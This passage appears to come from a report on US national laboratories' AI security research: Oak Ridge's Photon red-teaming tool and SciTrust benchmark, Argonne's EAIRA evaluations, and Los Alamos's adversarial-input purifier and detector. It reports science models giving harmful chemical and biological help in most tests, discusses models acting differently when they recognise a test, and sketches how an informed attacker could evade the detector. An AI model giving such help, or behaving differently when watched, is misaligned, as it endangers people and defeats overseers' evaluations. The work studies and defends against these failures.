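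PNNL's *Data Scientist II*, an undated advertisement for a less senior researcher, has a similar focus and a salary range of $114,000 to $182,100. PNNL's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer-AI Assurance*, also undated, offers a salary of up to $228,800 to someone who can turn research code into tools for missions. PNNL asks for a clearance for this job that covers sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods.

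Both research positions require US citizenship and the ability to obtain a security clearance, and involve work in secure environments. The less senior researcher would contribute to publications for outside audiences, so some results should become public. The laboratory may still know more about the internals of language models than its papers show.

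## Oak Ridge and Argonne's work on AI security and on testing models for science

Oak Ridge and Argonne each have an exascale supercomputer, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Oak Ridge uses its machine, Frontier, to search AI models for vulnerabilities, and Argonne uses Aurora to train its own language models. Researchers at both laboratories also test whether language models are good enough to help scientists. Unlike the mathematicians at Pacific Northwest, they mostly judge models by their answers.

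### The Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) launched the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. Its staff study how adversaries could attack AI systems and what risks those systems create, so that federal agencies know how far they can rely on the tools they adopt. ORNL named the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the science branch of the Department of Homeland Security as partners, but did not state the center's budget. The center began with cybersecurity, biometrics, the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation, subjects in which the laboratory already had expertise.

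The center's remit has since grown to include drones, other autonomous machines, and models small enough to run on microcontrollers, according to ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Staff also assess everything around a model, including its hardware, data sources and operators. That seems right for national-security systems, where an adversary may find it easier to tamper with the data than to fool the model.

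When the center launched, ORNL promised strategic reports and scientific studies, but research papers under the center's name are hard to find. Its public output is mostly descriptions of tools and accounts of events. For example, ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* describes a one-day summit where the center's members spoke to 40 researchers and guests about face recognition and the security of language models. Some of the center's work for its partners may never be published.

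Photon, the tool that ORNL has described in most detail, runs many vulnerability tests on an AI model at once so that developers can find and fix weaknesses. Jamison covered it in March 2026 in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*. According to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, it can try 60,000 test prompts an hour on Frontier, and it kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time. ORNL estimates that human testers could need years to do as much.

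These figures measure speed. ORNL does not report how many prompts exposed a weakness, how serious the weaknesses were, or which models had them. There are good reasons to keep some of this information private, but without it outsiders cannot tell whether Photon finds problems that a smaller, better-targeted effort would miss.

### What SciTrust measures

Three other Oak Ridge researchers have published their results in much more detail. Herron, Yin and Wang (2025), in *SciTrust 2.0*, expanded a set of tests that they had introduced at a 2024 workshop. TrustLLM, the study to which Livermore contributed, covers language models in general use, while SciTrust covers only their use in science. It has four parts:

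- **Truthfulness:** questions on biology, chemistry, physics and computer science, logic problems, and checks for invented content.
- **Adversarial robustness:** some of the same questions with spelling mistakes, synonyms or other changes that keep the meaning.
- **Scientific safety:** whether a model knows hazardous facts, and whether it gives harmful help when someone asks for it.
- **Scientific ethics:** yes-or-no judgements on research scenarios in eight areas, including animal testing, data privacy and research that could also serve harmful ends.

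Many of the questions came from existing collections. Herron and colleagues had GPT-4o write the new open-ended ones, because experts' time is expensive. In the 2024 version, a single prompt had produced questions and answers from individual research papers. The new process uses review articles, which cover a field more broadly, and has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads an article and writes questions with model answers, about 500 pairs for each of the four sciences.
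2. It criticizes each pair and writes a better question that a reader can understand without the article.
3. It criticizes the new answer and writes a final one.

Two groups of five scientists rated samples from each step and preferred the final versions. But each group saw only five pairs per step, so experts checked at most about ten of the roughly 2,000 final pairs. One question is how graph-based deep learning differs from traditional machine learning in predicting how drugs bind to their targets. Many answers would be acceptable, which makes grading difficult. The team compared each response with the reference answer by shared words and by similarity of meaning, and also had GPT-4o grade the response.

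For the ethics test, another OpenAI model wrote scenarios based on academic reviews, and people checked the scenarios. The published percentages imply about 100 scenarios per area.

### Did the science models do worse?

The team tested three general models and four science-specific models. One of the four, FORGE-L, has 25.6 billion parameters, and Oak Ridge trained it on Frontier using text from more than 200 million scientific articles.

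The table gives results for models tested without worked examples. The difficult science questions come from a public set called GPQA, and the ethics column is an average over the eight areas. The harmful-help columns show how often a model produced harmful content on request, so lower is better.

| Model | Difficult science questions | Ethics | Harmful help: chemical and biological | Harmful help: cybercrime | Hazardous biology knowledge |
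|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (general) | 74% | 99% | 0% | 19% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general) | 41% | 99% | 4% | 41% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | 38% | 99% | 14% | 53% | 66% |
| FORGE-L (science) | 11% | 48% | 70% | 17% | 12% |
| SciGLM (science) | 13% | 83% | 92% | 39% | 48% |
| Darwin 1.5 (science) | 54% | 58% | 14% | 6% | 37% |
| Galactica (science) | 29% | 49% | 56% | 17% | 63% |

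Herron and colleagues concluded that the science models had serious gaps in safety and ethics, and that general models may currently serve researchers better. The results on chemical and biological harm mostly support this. Three of the four science models gave harmful help more than half the time, while no general model did so more than 14 percent of the time. The test was small. The percentages imply only 28 prompts, so Claude's 4 percent is a single response. But the difference between Claude and SciGLM is large enough that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

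The pattern does not hold for cybercrime, where Claude and Llama 4 Scout gave harmful help more often than three of the science models. The general models also answered more questions about hazardous topics correctly. A model's danger depends on both how readily it helps and how useful its help is. FORGE-L may therefore be less dangerous than its 70 percent suggests, because it did no better than guessing on the hazardous biology questions. Galactica is more worrying because it complied with most of the chemical and biological requests and answered a fair number of the biology questions correctly.

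Some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with the test format. Llama 4 Scout got 31 percent on an easy set of science questions without examples and 97 percent after seeing two. The examples presumably showed it how to write answers that the scoring software could read, since two are too few to teach the science. FORGE-L's 11 percent on GPQA is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a similar problem. Darwin's GPQA score, by contrast, fell from 54 percent without examples to 13 percent with two.

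The ethics scores also changed a lot with two examples. Darwin's average rose from 58 to 89 percent and Galactica's from 49 to 69 percent, while SciGLM's fell from 83 to 71 percent. The general models still led by at least 10 percentage points, but the original gap overstates how much worse the science models are at ethical reasoning.

It is also unclear whether specializing in science caused the gap. The general models were newer and came from companies that put far more work into teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Llama 4 Scout's training data contained about 150 times as many tokens as FORGE-L's. A fairer experiment would test one general model before and after further training on scientific papers. Darwin's developers started from LLaMA-7B, a general model, so comparing the two would be an easy start. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that trains its own science model should not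 assume that the model will refuse dangerous requests.

In the robustness tests on altered multiple-choice questions, o4-mini lost the least accuracy, followed by Claude and then FORGE-L, while Llama 4 Scout lost a great deal. FORGE-L had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

### Argonne's method for judging a research assistant

Argonne researchers take a broader view in *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), treating the model as a possible research assistant that would search the literature, propose hypotheses, plan experiments, analyse results and write reports. Their method combines four techniques, ranging from narrow ones that need few resources to realistic ones that need many. Argonne funded the work through LDRD, and Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore contributed to it.

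Multiple-choice questions can test a model's knowledge across a wide field, and software can mark thousands of answers. For astronomy, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 questions from 885 review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 85 percent. Within most families of models, scoring 3.5 percentage points higher cost about ten times as much, which matters to a laboratory paying for millions of queries.

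A second collection, AI4S, covers five sciences. Argonne recruited 140 experts to write and review questions, and reviewers accepted 254 of the first 317 they assessed. Llama 3 70B answered 26 percent of these correctly, compared with 49 percent on GPQA, and Cappello and colleagues concluded that AI4S was harder. Part of the difference comes from AI4S offering five options instead of four. Another part may come from contributors being able to try their questions on small models such as Llama 3 and submit ones that were hard enough. Questions chosen because they are hard for a small Llama model will probably be hard for a larger one from the same family, and may be easier for other models.

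Open-ended questions test whether a model can produce something that works. SciCode, for example, has 80 programming problems from real research, divided into 338 steps. Software runs the model's code to check it. Models could solve many of the steps, but the best solved only 7.7 percent of the full problems, a weakness that a multiple-choice test could not have exposed. Those models are now old, and current ones would presumably do far better.

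Seven experts graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about atomic layer deposition, a way of building up a material one very thin layer at a time. The answers averaged 3.7 out of 5, but the experts found at least five cases of invented content. The answers were worse for harder questions, which are the ones a scientist is most likely to want help with.

### A lab-style experiment on saving checkpoints

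In a lab-style experiment, an expert works through a real research problem with several models, giving each the same prompts and grading every reply. This shows where in the research process a model fails and whether it can recover when the expert asks again.

One experiment used a problem from computer science, which was to design a way of saving checkpoints with almost no delay to training. A checkpoint is a copy of a large language model's weights and the other numbers needed to resume training after a failure. Developers save checkpoints regularly because training can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. If training stops for every copy, these expensive processors sit idle.

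The solution depends on a simple observation. In each round of training, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), the software works out how to change each weight (the backward pass), and only then do the weights change. The computer can therefore copy the weights during the two passes without mixing old and new values. If the passes take F and B seconds and the copy takes C seconds, the delay is roughly:

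delay = max(0, C − F − B)

For instance, if the passes took 3 and 6 seconds, a 7-second copy would cause no delay, and an 11-second copy would cause a 2-second delay.

Researchers had published this solution a few months earlier, in a paper that won a conference prize. In August 2024, the Argonne team tested whether models could reproduce it, grading them from A (the standard of a human researcher) to F. Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B got an F for the literature search because they invented references. GPT-4o invented none, but it got a D because most of what it found was irrelevant. For the design, GPT-4o got a C after two follow-up prompts and some contradictory answers, and Claude 3 proposed a system that would not work.

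Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, found the prizewinning paper and got an A for both. A good assistant should find such a paper in a literature search, but this makes the A for the design weak evidence that the model could have solved the problem unaided.

The team later found that GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key observation, while o1-preview needed one. However, o1-preview also had special instructions for scientific work, so the difference may not be due entirely to the newer model. The comparison also covers only one problem. Two researchers spent five or six hours analysing the models on a task like this, which limits how many problems a laboratory can cover.

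### What happens when scientists choose the questions

In field-style experiments, researchers study many ordinary conversations between scientists and a model. Nobody assigns the tasks, so the conversations can reveal uses and failures that test designers did not anticipate. Ideally, software would collect the conversations while people worked and treat behavior such as rephrasing a question or giving up as evidence that the model had failed.

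Argonne's first attempt was an organized session in November 2024, when researchers brought their own problems to o1-preview. They held 180 conversations and then answered a survey:

- 82 percent considered such models very important or critical to their team's success.
- 59 percent reported a noticeable or significant gain in productivity.
- 51 percent compared the model to a PhD student or postdoc.
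- 21 percent thought its solutions were notably novel or groundbreaking.

The survey measured opinions, and a persuasive wrong answer can leave a user satisfied. It also could not show which of the model's skills were weak. The team therefore had Llama 3.3 70B read 125 of the conversations and rate o1-preview on 29 scientific skills. The ratings were good for knowledge and communication, and poor for evaluating evidence critically and designing experiments. Cappello and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which people still need to check.

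### Confidence and chemical risk

The Argonne team also studied whether a model's answers become less consistent when it is likely to be wrong. Chemists can write the same molecule as several strings of text. The team asked GPT-4 a chemistry question repeatedly with one string and then with another. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the responses, which is higher when the responses vary more.

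Changing the string that represented a molecule usually made the models less accurate, even though the molecule was the same. On questions about molecules' properties, the chance that a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one was between 55 and 77 percent, where 50 percent would be no better than guessing. When the models predicted the products of reactions, the chance was 86 to 99 percent. They got most of those predictions wrong, but a scientist could have used the uncertainty to judge which ones to ignore.

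Safety is a smaller part of the method. Livermore helped develop CHEMRISK, which tests how well models handle chemistry relevant to explosives, using stand-in properties such as crystal density. A high score on this test is a cause for concern. On molecular design, GPT-4o scored 40 percent and the newer o1 scored 100 percent. Every published score is a multiple of 20 percent, which suggests about five questions per category, so these are only early trials.

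### AuroraGPT and access to a model's internals

EAIRA grew out of AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to train language models for science. The laboratory's *Evaluation and Safety* lists 17 people on the evaluation team, led by Franck Cappello with Sandeep Madireddy and Bo Li of the University of Chicago. The team plans to test models for knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

A laboratory that trains its own model has the data, the weights and the checkpoints from every stage of training. Its researchers can search the data for the source of a false statement, compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, and change the weights to test an explanation of that behaviour. Users of a closed commercial model can do none of this, and most models with public weights come without their training data. Some do include it, such as the Pythia models that Pacific Northwest compared,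 so AuroraGPT would not be unique.

The AuroraGPT project has trained fairly small models so far. *AuroraGPT*, by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), describes plans for models of 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. By December 2025, Foreman's *AuroraGPT* (2025) showed training runs for a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and another with 2 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. Aurora can handle much larger models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a separate project that ran a model with 220 billion parameters on Aurora.

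A public release of AuroraGPT's weights is hard to find. Scientists at DOE laboratories and in the Genesis Mission can use the model through a service at Argonne, according to *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026). Such a service normally returns only a model's answers, which are not enough to study its internals.

The U.S. Department of Energy is developing Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientists, with the company Arcee. In September 2026 the department still described the model as forthcoming. The department has asked outside groups to contribute data and tests.

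Published research on AuroraGPT's internal workings is also hard to find. Argonne National Laboratory's *Publications* lists work presented at meetings on optimization, efficient reasoning, astrophysics and supercomputing, and that work could include a paper on the model's internals. Oak Ridge has had the same opportunity to study the internals of FORGE-L, but the SciTrust study tested only the model's answers.

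### Leaked questions, machine graders and models that notice a test

SciTrust would be most useful early in choosing a model, and EAIRA's lab-style experiments later. With SciTrust, a laboratory can ask many models the same questions and compare them on safety and ethics as well as knowledge. The lab-style experiments take too long to run on that many models, but they show much more about whether a scientist would benefit from the few that remain. The published lab-style and field-style experiments did not test safety, so a laboratory that used only those could choose a capable assistant that also gives dangerous advice.

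Leaked questions can make any model look better than it is, because a model trained on a question and its answer may only need to reproduce the answer. SciTrust relies partly on old public collections, and Oak Ridge has also released its new tests, so future models may be trained on them. The new questions come from articles in a public dataset meant for training language models, so some models had probably already been trained on the source material.

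Argonne plans to keep about 70 percent of its newly written questions private and to replace them over time. With AuroraGPT, the team could also search the training data for each question. A simple search would miss reworded copies, but a sudden jump in the score between two checkpoints might reveal them.

Grading by another model is harder to fix. Cappello and colleagues list known biases in models acting as judges, which may favour the first answer they read, a longer answer or one they wrote themselves. GPT-4o wrote SciTrust's open questions, altered them for the robustness test and graded the responses. It gave o4-mini, also from OpenAI, 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1 and Claude 0.78 to 0.81, although Claude's answers shared more words with the reference answers. Bias could explain some of o4-mini's lead but probably not all of it, because o4-mini also beat Claude on most of the multiple-choice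 tests, which don't need a judge.

The results of SciTrust's two automatic checks for invented content differ even more. One looks for contradictions between a model's repeated answers to the same question, and it flagged 23 percent of Claude's chemistry answers, the second-best result of the seven models. The other compares each answer with a reference, and it flagged 91 percent, the worst result of the seven. The first check misses a mistake that a model makes every time, and the second may flag correct details that the reference lacks.

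Argonne's use of Llama 3.3 to rate o1-preview has a different weakness, since a judge may miss errors in work that it could not do itself. The team also used a model's ratings to predict which multiple-choice questions the human reviewers would accept, and the predictions were right 72 percent of the time. The reviewers accepted 80 percent of the questions they assessed, so always predicting "accept" might have done better. Human grades are an imperfect standard too, since the reviewers agreed on only 61 percent of the questions that several had read, although experts can explain why they disagree.

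Neither study checks whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Multiple-choice questions are obviously a test, and so are SciTrust's ethics scenarios, which ask the model to label research as ethical or unethical. Even a model that cannot recognize a test may give the right label but not act in line with it. SciGLM had the best ethics score of the science models, 83 percent, but gave harmful help with 92 percent of the chemical and biological requests.

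Argonne's field-style conversations are closer to normal use, because scientists bring problems they want to solve. Conversations collected in the background would be closer still. But few scientists will ask for something dangerous or unethical, so researchers would have to plant such requests in otherwise ordinary work and compare the responses with those the model gives to the same requests in a quiz. With AuroraGPT, Argonne could also compare the model's internal activity in the two cases and look for a difference even when the answers are the same.

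## Los Alamos's work on defending and comparing neural networks

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defends neural networks by removing or detecting an attacker's changes to their inputs. The team doesn't change the networks themselves, whereas Livermore's researchers train networks to withstand attacks. Other Los Alamos researchers have asked whether networks of different designs learn the same things, which matters to anyone who studies one model in the hope of understanding another.

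### Who does the work

Manish Bhattarai, Minh Vu and Geigh Zollicoffer worked on both the cleaning method and the detection method, mostly with colleagues in the laboratory's Theoretical Division. LDRD paid for the cleaning method, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* (2025). The team tested it for several weeks on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025) credits LDRD and the laboratory's computing programme for the detection method. The laboratory says only that the cleaning method could be used for national security.

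Staff in the information-sciences and cyber-systems groups also study trustworthy AI. The leader of the AI team in information sciences has run projects on AI risk assessment and on uncertainty quantification, both now finished. The public listing of the risk-assessment project gives only its title, so it is unclear whether the project dealt with failures of the laboratory's own models or with other people's possible uses of AI.

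### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

In 2025 the team presented its cleaning method at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, explain how it uses a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. To train such a model, developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that software can remove it. After t steps, a picture x has become:

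xₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) z

Here z is random noise, and aₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases, so less and less of the picture remains.

A defender can use the same model to purify a suspicious picture by adding noise and then removing it. With a standard noise schedule, the noise after 100 steps is typically about five times as large as the biggest change an attacker can make at the usual limit of 8/255. This noise drowns out the attacker's coordinated changes. The model then rebuilds a picture like the ones it learned from, ideally without the attacker's changes.

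The noise also hides the picture itself. In the team's illustration, purification from step 200 returned nearly the original picture, but purification from step 500 returned a different one. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack, but not so strong that the picture changes and the classifier gets it wrong.

LoRID's main idea is to use many short rounds of noise and cleaning instead of one long round. The team justified this with a simplified case in which the picture is itself random, with a variance of 1. The smallest average squared error that any cleaning method can achieve is then:

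1 / (1 + aₜ/(1 − aₜ)) = 1 − aₜ

This comes to about 0.10 for one round of 100 steps and about 0.002 for a round of 10 steps, so the team's bound for ten 10-step rounds is about 0.02. The standard schedule starts with very little noise per step and increases it, so short rounds never reach the noisiest steps.

This comparison may overstate the benefit of short rounds, because ten short rounds add only about a fifth as much noise in total and so might remove less of the attack. The team proved that noise never makes attacked pictures easier to tell from clean ones, but did not prove how quickly the difference disappears. Its bound on the final error also includes the full size of the attack. The theory therefore bounds the damage to the picture, while the evidence that LoRID removes attacks comes from experiments.

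### What the low-rank step adds

LoRID can also compress a picture before the diffusion rounds. A picture of vertical stripes has identical rows, so one row is enough to reproduce it. A table of numbers is called low-rank if a few such patterns can rebuild all of it. Photographs are only roughly low-rank, but a modest number of patterns captures most of what they show. LoRID rearranges the picture into an array with more than two dimensions, uses Tucker decomposition to find the strongest patterns along each dimension, and discards the rest.

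This helps if the discarded part contains more of the attack than of the picture. If T is the compression and δ the attacker's changes, then:

‖x − T(x + δ)‖ ≤ ‖x − T(x)‖ + ‖T(δ)‖

The first term on the right is the detail that compression removes from the picture, and the second is the part of the attack that survives. Compression is worthwhile when their sum is smaller than the attack itself, which is more likely for a large attack.

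The experiments fit this prediction. At the usual limit of 8/255, LoRID classified 88.39 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without the low-rank step and 88.12 percent with it. At 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness scale, the step raised accuracy from 69.87 to 78.04 percent. However, the team also changed the number and length of the diffusion rounds, so the step may not account for the whole gain. The attackers in these tests did not know about the purifier.

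The team left this step out on large datasets because finding the patterns takes too long, and the main CIFAR-10 results don't use it either. Most of LoRID's best-known results therefore come from the repeated diffusion alone, although the method is partly named after the omitted step.

### How much the attacker knew

The table shows LoRID's accuracy with and without an attack. DiffPure is an earlier diffusion purifier. The CelebA-HQ task is to detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses.

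| Pictures and attack limit | How the attacker treated the purifier | LoRID, no attack | LoRID, attacked | DiffPure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Did not know about it | 90.41% | 88.39% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Calculated exact gradients through it | 84.20% | 59.14% | 46.88% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Calculated gradients through a shortened version | 73.98% | 56.54% | 44.39% |
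| CelebA-HQ, 16/255 | Ignored it when calculating gradients | 98.91% | 97.80% | 90.63% |

The first row is the most impressive CIFAR-10 result but the least informative, because the attacker knew nothing about LoRID's purifier. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared LoRID's 88.39 percent with 65.24 percent for an adversarially trained network that the attacker knew completely.

LoRID did worse than the adversarially trained network in the second row, which is a fairer test. With a larger classifier, LoRID reached 66.40 percent, about the same as the 66.60 percent for adversarial training without extra data. Livermore's best network scored 73.71 percent and was also more accurate on unaltered pictures. The team tested the informed attacker on only 512 pictures, so each LoRID figure could be off by about 4 percentage points. LoRID therefore appears to improve clearly on earlier purifiers, but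 not on the best adversarial training for CIFAR-10.

The two CIFAR-10 rows also use different settings. LoRID apparently ran 5 rounds of 39 steps against the uninformed attacker and 24 rounds of 20 steps against the informed one. A real defender would have to choose one setting without knowing which attacker to expect.

In the laboratory's announcement, Vu said that the team could now purify data before using it to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. This claim goes beyond the published experiments, which purified images for classifiers that other people had already trained. Someone who poisons training data may make different changes, such as adding wrong labels, which purifying the images would not correct.

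### Why published defences often fail

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making gradients hard to calculate or useless to an attacker. The researchers found ways around this, breaking six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although their designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew about the defence.

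Such defences fail because the small changes that fool the classifier still exist when the gradient is hidden, and the attacker only needs another way to find them. One way is to run the defence normally but calculate the gradient as if the defence left the picture unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

Diffusion purifiers are especially hard to test because they are random and have many steps. An exact attack has to store the calculations for every step, which takes a lot of memory. Zollicoffer and colleagues mention this memory requirement as a reason to use more steps. More steps do make an attack harder to run, but a defence that depends on this becomes weaker as computers improve or someone finds a shortcut.

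DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Its developers reported 70.64 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later evaluation that found such gains were overestimated. The LoRID study reports 46.88 percent for DiffPure.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on another diffusion purifier, apparently one that LoRID outperformed on ImageNet. The first attack left accuracy at 69 percent because its approximate gradients were useless. The second targeted a weaker version of the purifier, with only nine diffusion steps, and left accuracy at about 20 percent. It covered only 64 images and took two days on two graphics processors. The results are not directly comparable, but the first alone would have been a poor guide to the purifier's security.

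The Los Alamos team tested LoRID against attackers who knew about it, a stronger test than many earlier defences received. On CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the number and length of the rounds, calculated exact gradients and averaged them over 20 runs. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet, where the attacker used an approximation, and weakest for CelebA-HQ, where the attacker ignored the purifier when calculating gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works badly against diffusion. Ignoring a blur filter or JPEG compression does little harm to an attack because they leave a clean picture nearly unchanged, but a diffusion purifier changes even clean pictures considerably. The 97.80 percent may therefore be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of LoRID.

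Independent re-tests of LoRID are hard to find. The most useful one would test the full method, including the low-rank step, against an attacker who knows about every part of it.

### Detecting altered inputs

A warning that someone has altered an input can be useful even when a defender cannot reliably clean it. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) developed a detector of altered inputs for models that link images and text, and tested it on two families of such models, CLIP and BLIP. They presented the work, *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

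CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, which act as coordinates in a shared space. It classifies a picture by finding the label, such as "cat" or "dog", whose position is closest to the picture's. An attacker changes the picture slightly so that its position moves closer to a wrong label.

The detector measures the overall shape of the points with persistent homology. Imagine slowly raising a distance threshold and joining any two points that are closer together than the threshold. At first every point is on its own, then nearby points form groups, and finally all the groups merge. Loops and cavities can also appear and disappear. If a feature appears at threshold b and disappears at threshold d, it contributes to the total persistence:

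P = Σ (d − b)^α

The exponent α controls how much weight long-lasting features get. Each point starts as its own group at threshold 0, so with α = 1 the contribution from merging groups is the total length of the shortest set of links connecting all the points. The team found these groups more useful for detection than loops or cavities.

Suppose "cat" and "dog" are 10 units apart, so P for the labels is 10. Two cat pictures are 1 unit apart, as are two dog pictures, and the two pairs are 10 units from each other. The links are 1, 1 and 10, so P for the pictures is 12 and the mismatch with the labels is 2. If attacks spread each pair to 4 units apart, the links become 4, 4 and 10, so P rises to 18 and the mismatch grows to 8.

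Vu and colleagues expect attacks to spread points out because an attack only has to change which label is closest, not place the altered picture where real pictures with that label would be. In simulations, looser clusters had higher total persistence, as expected. The team also found that CLIP's outputs for one CIFAR-10 class were more tightly clustered for unaltered pictures than for attacked ones.

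Vu and colleagues then replaced a growing share of a batch of clean pictures with attacked ones. The mismatch rose steadily in 58 of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and attack they list. Five of the seven exceptions involved the simplest attack, a single step along the gradient, which may create new clusters. A second topological measure also changed steadily in most cases, but it rose for some models and fell for others, so an alarm threshold set for one model would not carry over to another. Malicious text had similar effects in a smaller experiment with three versions of CLIP.

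*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) had already used persistent homology for this purpose, applying it to the activity inside a network as it processed an input. The Los Alamos team's contribution was to compare the shape of the image data with that of the text.

### How well the detector works

The detector compares a suspicious batch with a clean one using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. If k measures how similar two pictures are, the statistic is:

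average k(clean, clean) + average k(suspicious, suspicious) − 2 × average k(clean, suspicious)

It is close to zero if both batches come from the same source. An earlier method, SAMMD, measures similarity using features from the model under attack. Vu and colleagues added information on how much each picture affects the topological mismatch.

The tests used batches of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, and kept the false alarm rate to about 5 percent. SAMMD already detected almost every attacked CIFAR-10 batch, which left little room for improvement. The table shows the new method's gains over SAMMD, in percentage points, against a standard multi-step attack.

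| Model under attack | Gain at a limit of 1/255 | Gain at a limit of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5 | 0 |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7 | 0 |

The zeros are cases where both methods caught every attacked batch. Each test had 100 trials, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the largest are probably real. With batches of 500 pictures, SAMMD detects all the attacks by itself, so the new method is most useful when the changes are slight and few pictures are available. This advantage is narrower than the laboratory suggested in its announcement.

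The detector also needs a batch of pictures to work. In the main detection tests, every picture in the suspicious batch had been attacked, but a real adversary might alter only one satellite image out of thousands. An alarm would apply to the whole batch, so an analyst would still have to work out which pictures to distrust.

Detectors have a poor record against informed attackers. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods, including an early one based on maximum mean discrepancy. Vu and colleagues tested six ways of attacking the classifier, but no attacker who was also trying to avoid the detector. Such an attacker could minimize:

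score of the correct label + λ × topological mismatch

Here λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The team had to make the mismatch differentiable to build the detector, so an attacker could use the same gradients to reduce the mismatch. An attacker might also avoid detection by aiming for the middle of the wrong label's cluster, since the detector depends on attackers not doing this. Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer (2025) have released the detector's code, so other researchers can test both attacks.

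### Do robust networks resemble each other?

An earlier Los Alamos study, *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), compared what image classifiers of different designs learn. Haydn Jones and three colleagues measured how similar the networks were using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Pacific Northwest researchers later applied to language models.

*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains why CKA can mislead. Suppose one network recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so both networks respond to the same pictures and CKA rates them as similar, even though they rely on different evidence.

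The team's solution was to make pictures that contain only the features a particular network uses. The software starts with a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and gradually changes it until the network responds to it as it does to a chosen picture of a cat:

minimize over s: ‖R(s) − R(cat)‖

R is the network's activity just before its final layer, and s starts as the toucan. For the tail network, the result would be a toucan with a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. The ear network would not respond to this picture as it does to a cat, which shows that the two networks differ.

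Across nine designs trained on ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.67 out of 1 on ordinary pictures and much lower on the altered ones. Among networks with adversarial training, however, similarity rose with robustness, even between different designs. One plausible explanation is that pictures contain many fragile patterns, and different designs learn different ones. Adversarial training would make those patterns unreliable, leaving fewer features to learn from.

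Jones suggested that studying one robust network might reveal something about every other network. If so, a laboratory that cannot inspect a company's private model could learn about it by studying an open one. This would also help attackers, who could practise on a robust network of their own.

Other researchers have partly confirmed the finding. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which independently proposed much the same measure, also found that adversarial training made four networks of two different types more alike. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three datasets. Robust networks were more alike on all three datasets when the pictures were made to isolate a network's features. On ordinary pictures,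 they were more alike for ImageNet but not consistently for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Klabunde and colleagues also found that the more robust the networks were, the less often they gave ordinary pictures the same labels. Two robust networks can apparently extract much the same features from a picture and still label it differently. The cause seemed to be the final layer, which turns a network's features into a label. When the researchers replaced that layer with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more, even though they became less accurate.

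Findings about the features of one robust image classifier may therefore apply to another, but findings about its mistakes may not. Anyone studying an open model as a substitute for a private one would still need to compare the two models' answers. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and most of the similarity depended on adversarial training, so they give little reason to expect similar results for language models.

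## The laboratories' part in testing frontier models

Staff at the DOE laboratories also help the government test companies' frontier models. This work relies more on their knowledge of weapons and dangerous biology than on the laboratories' research into neural networks.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the US government created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce so that agencies could test advanced models together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members would develop evaluation methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave) in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

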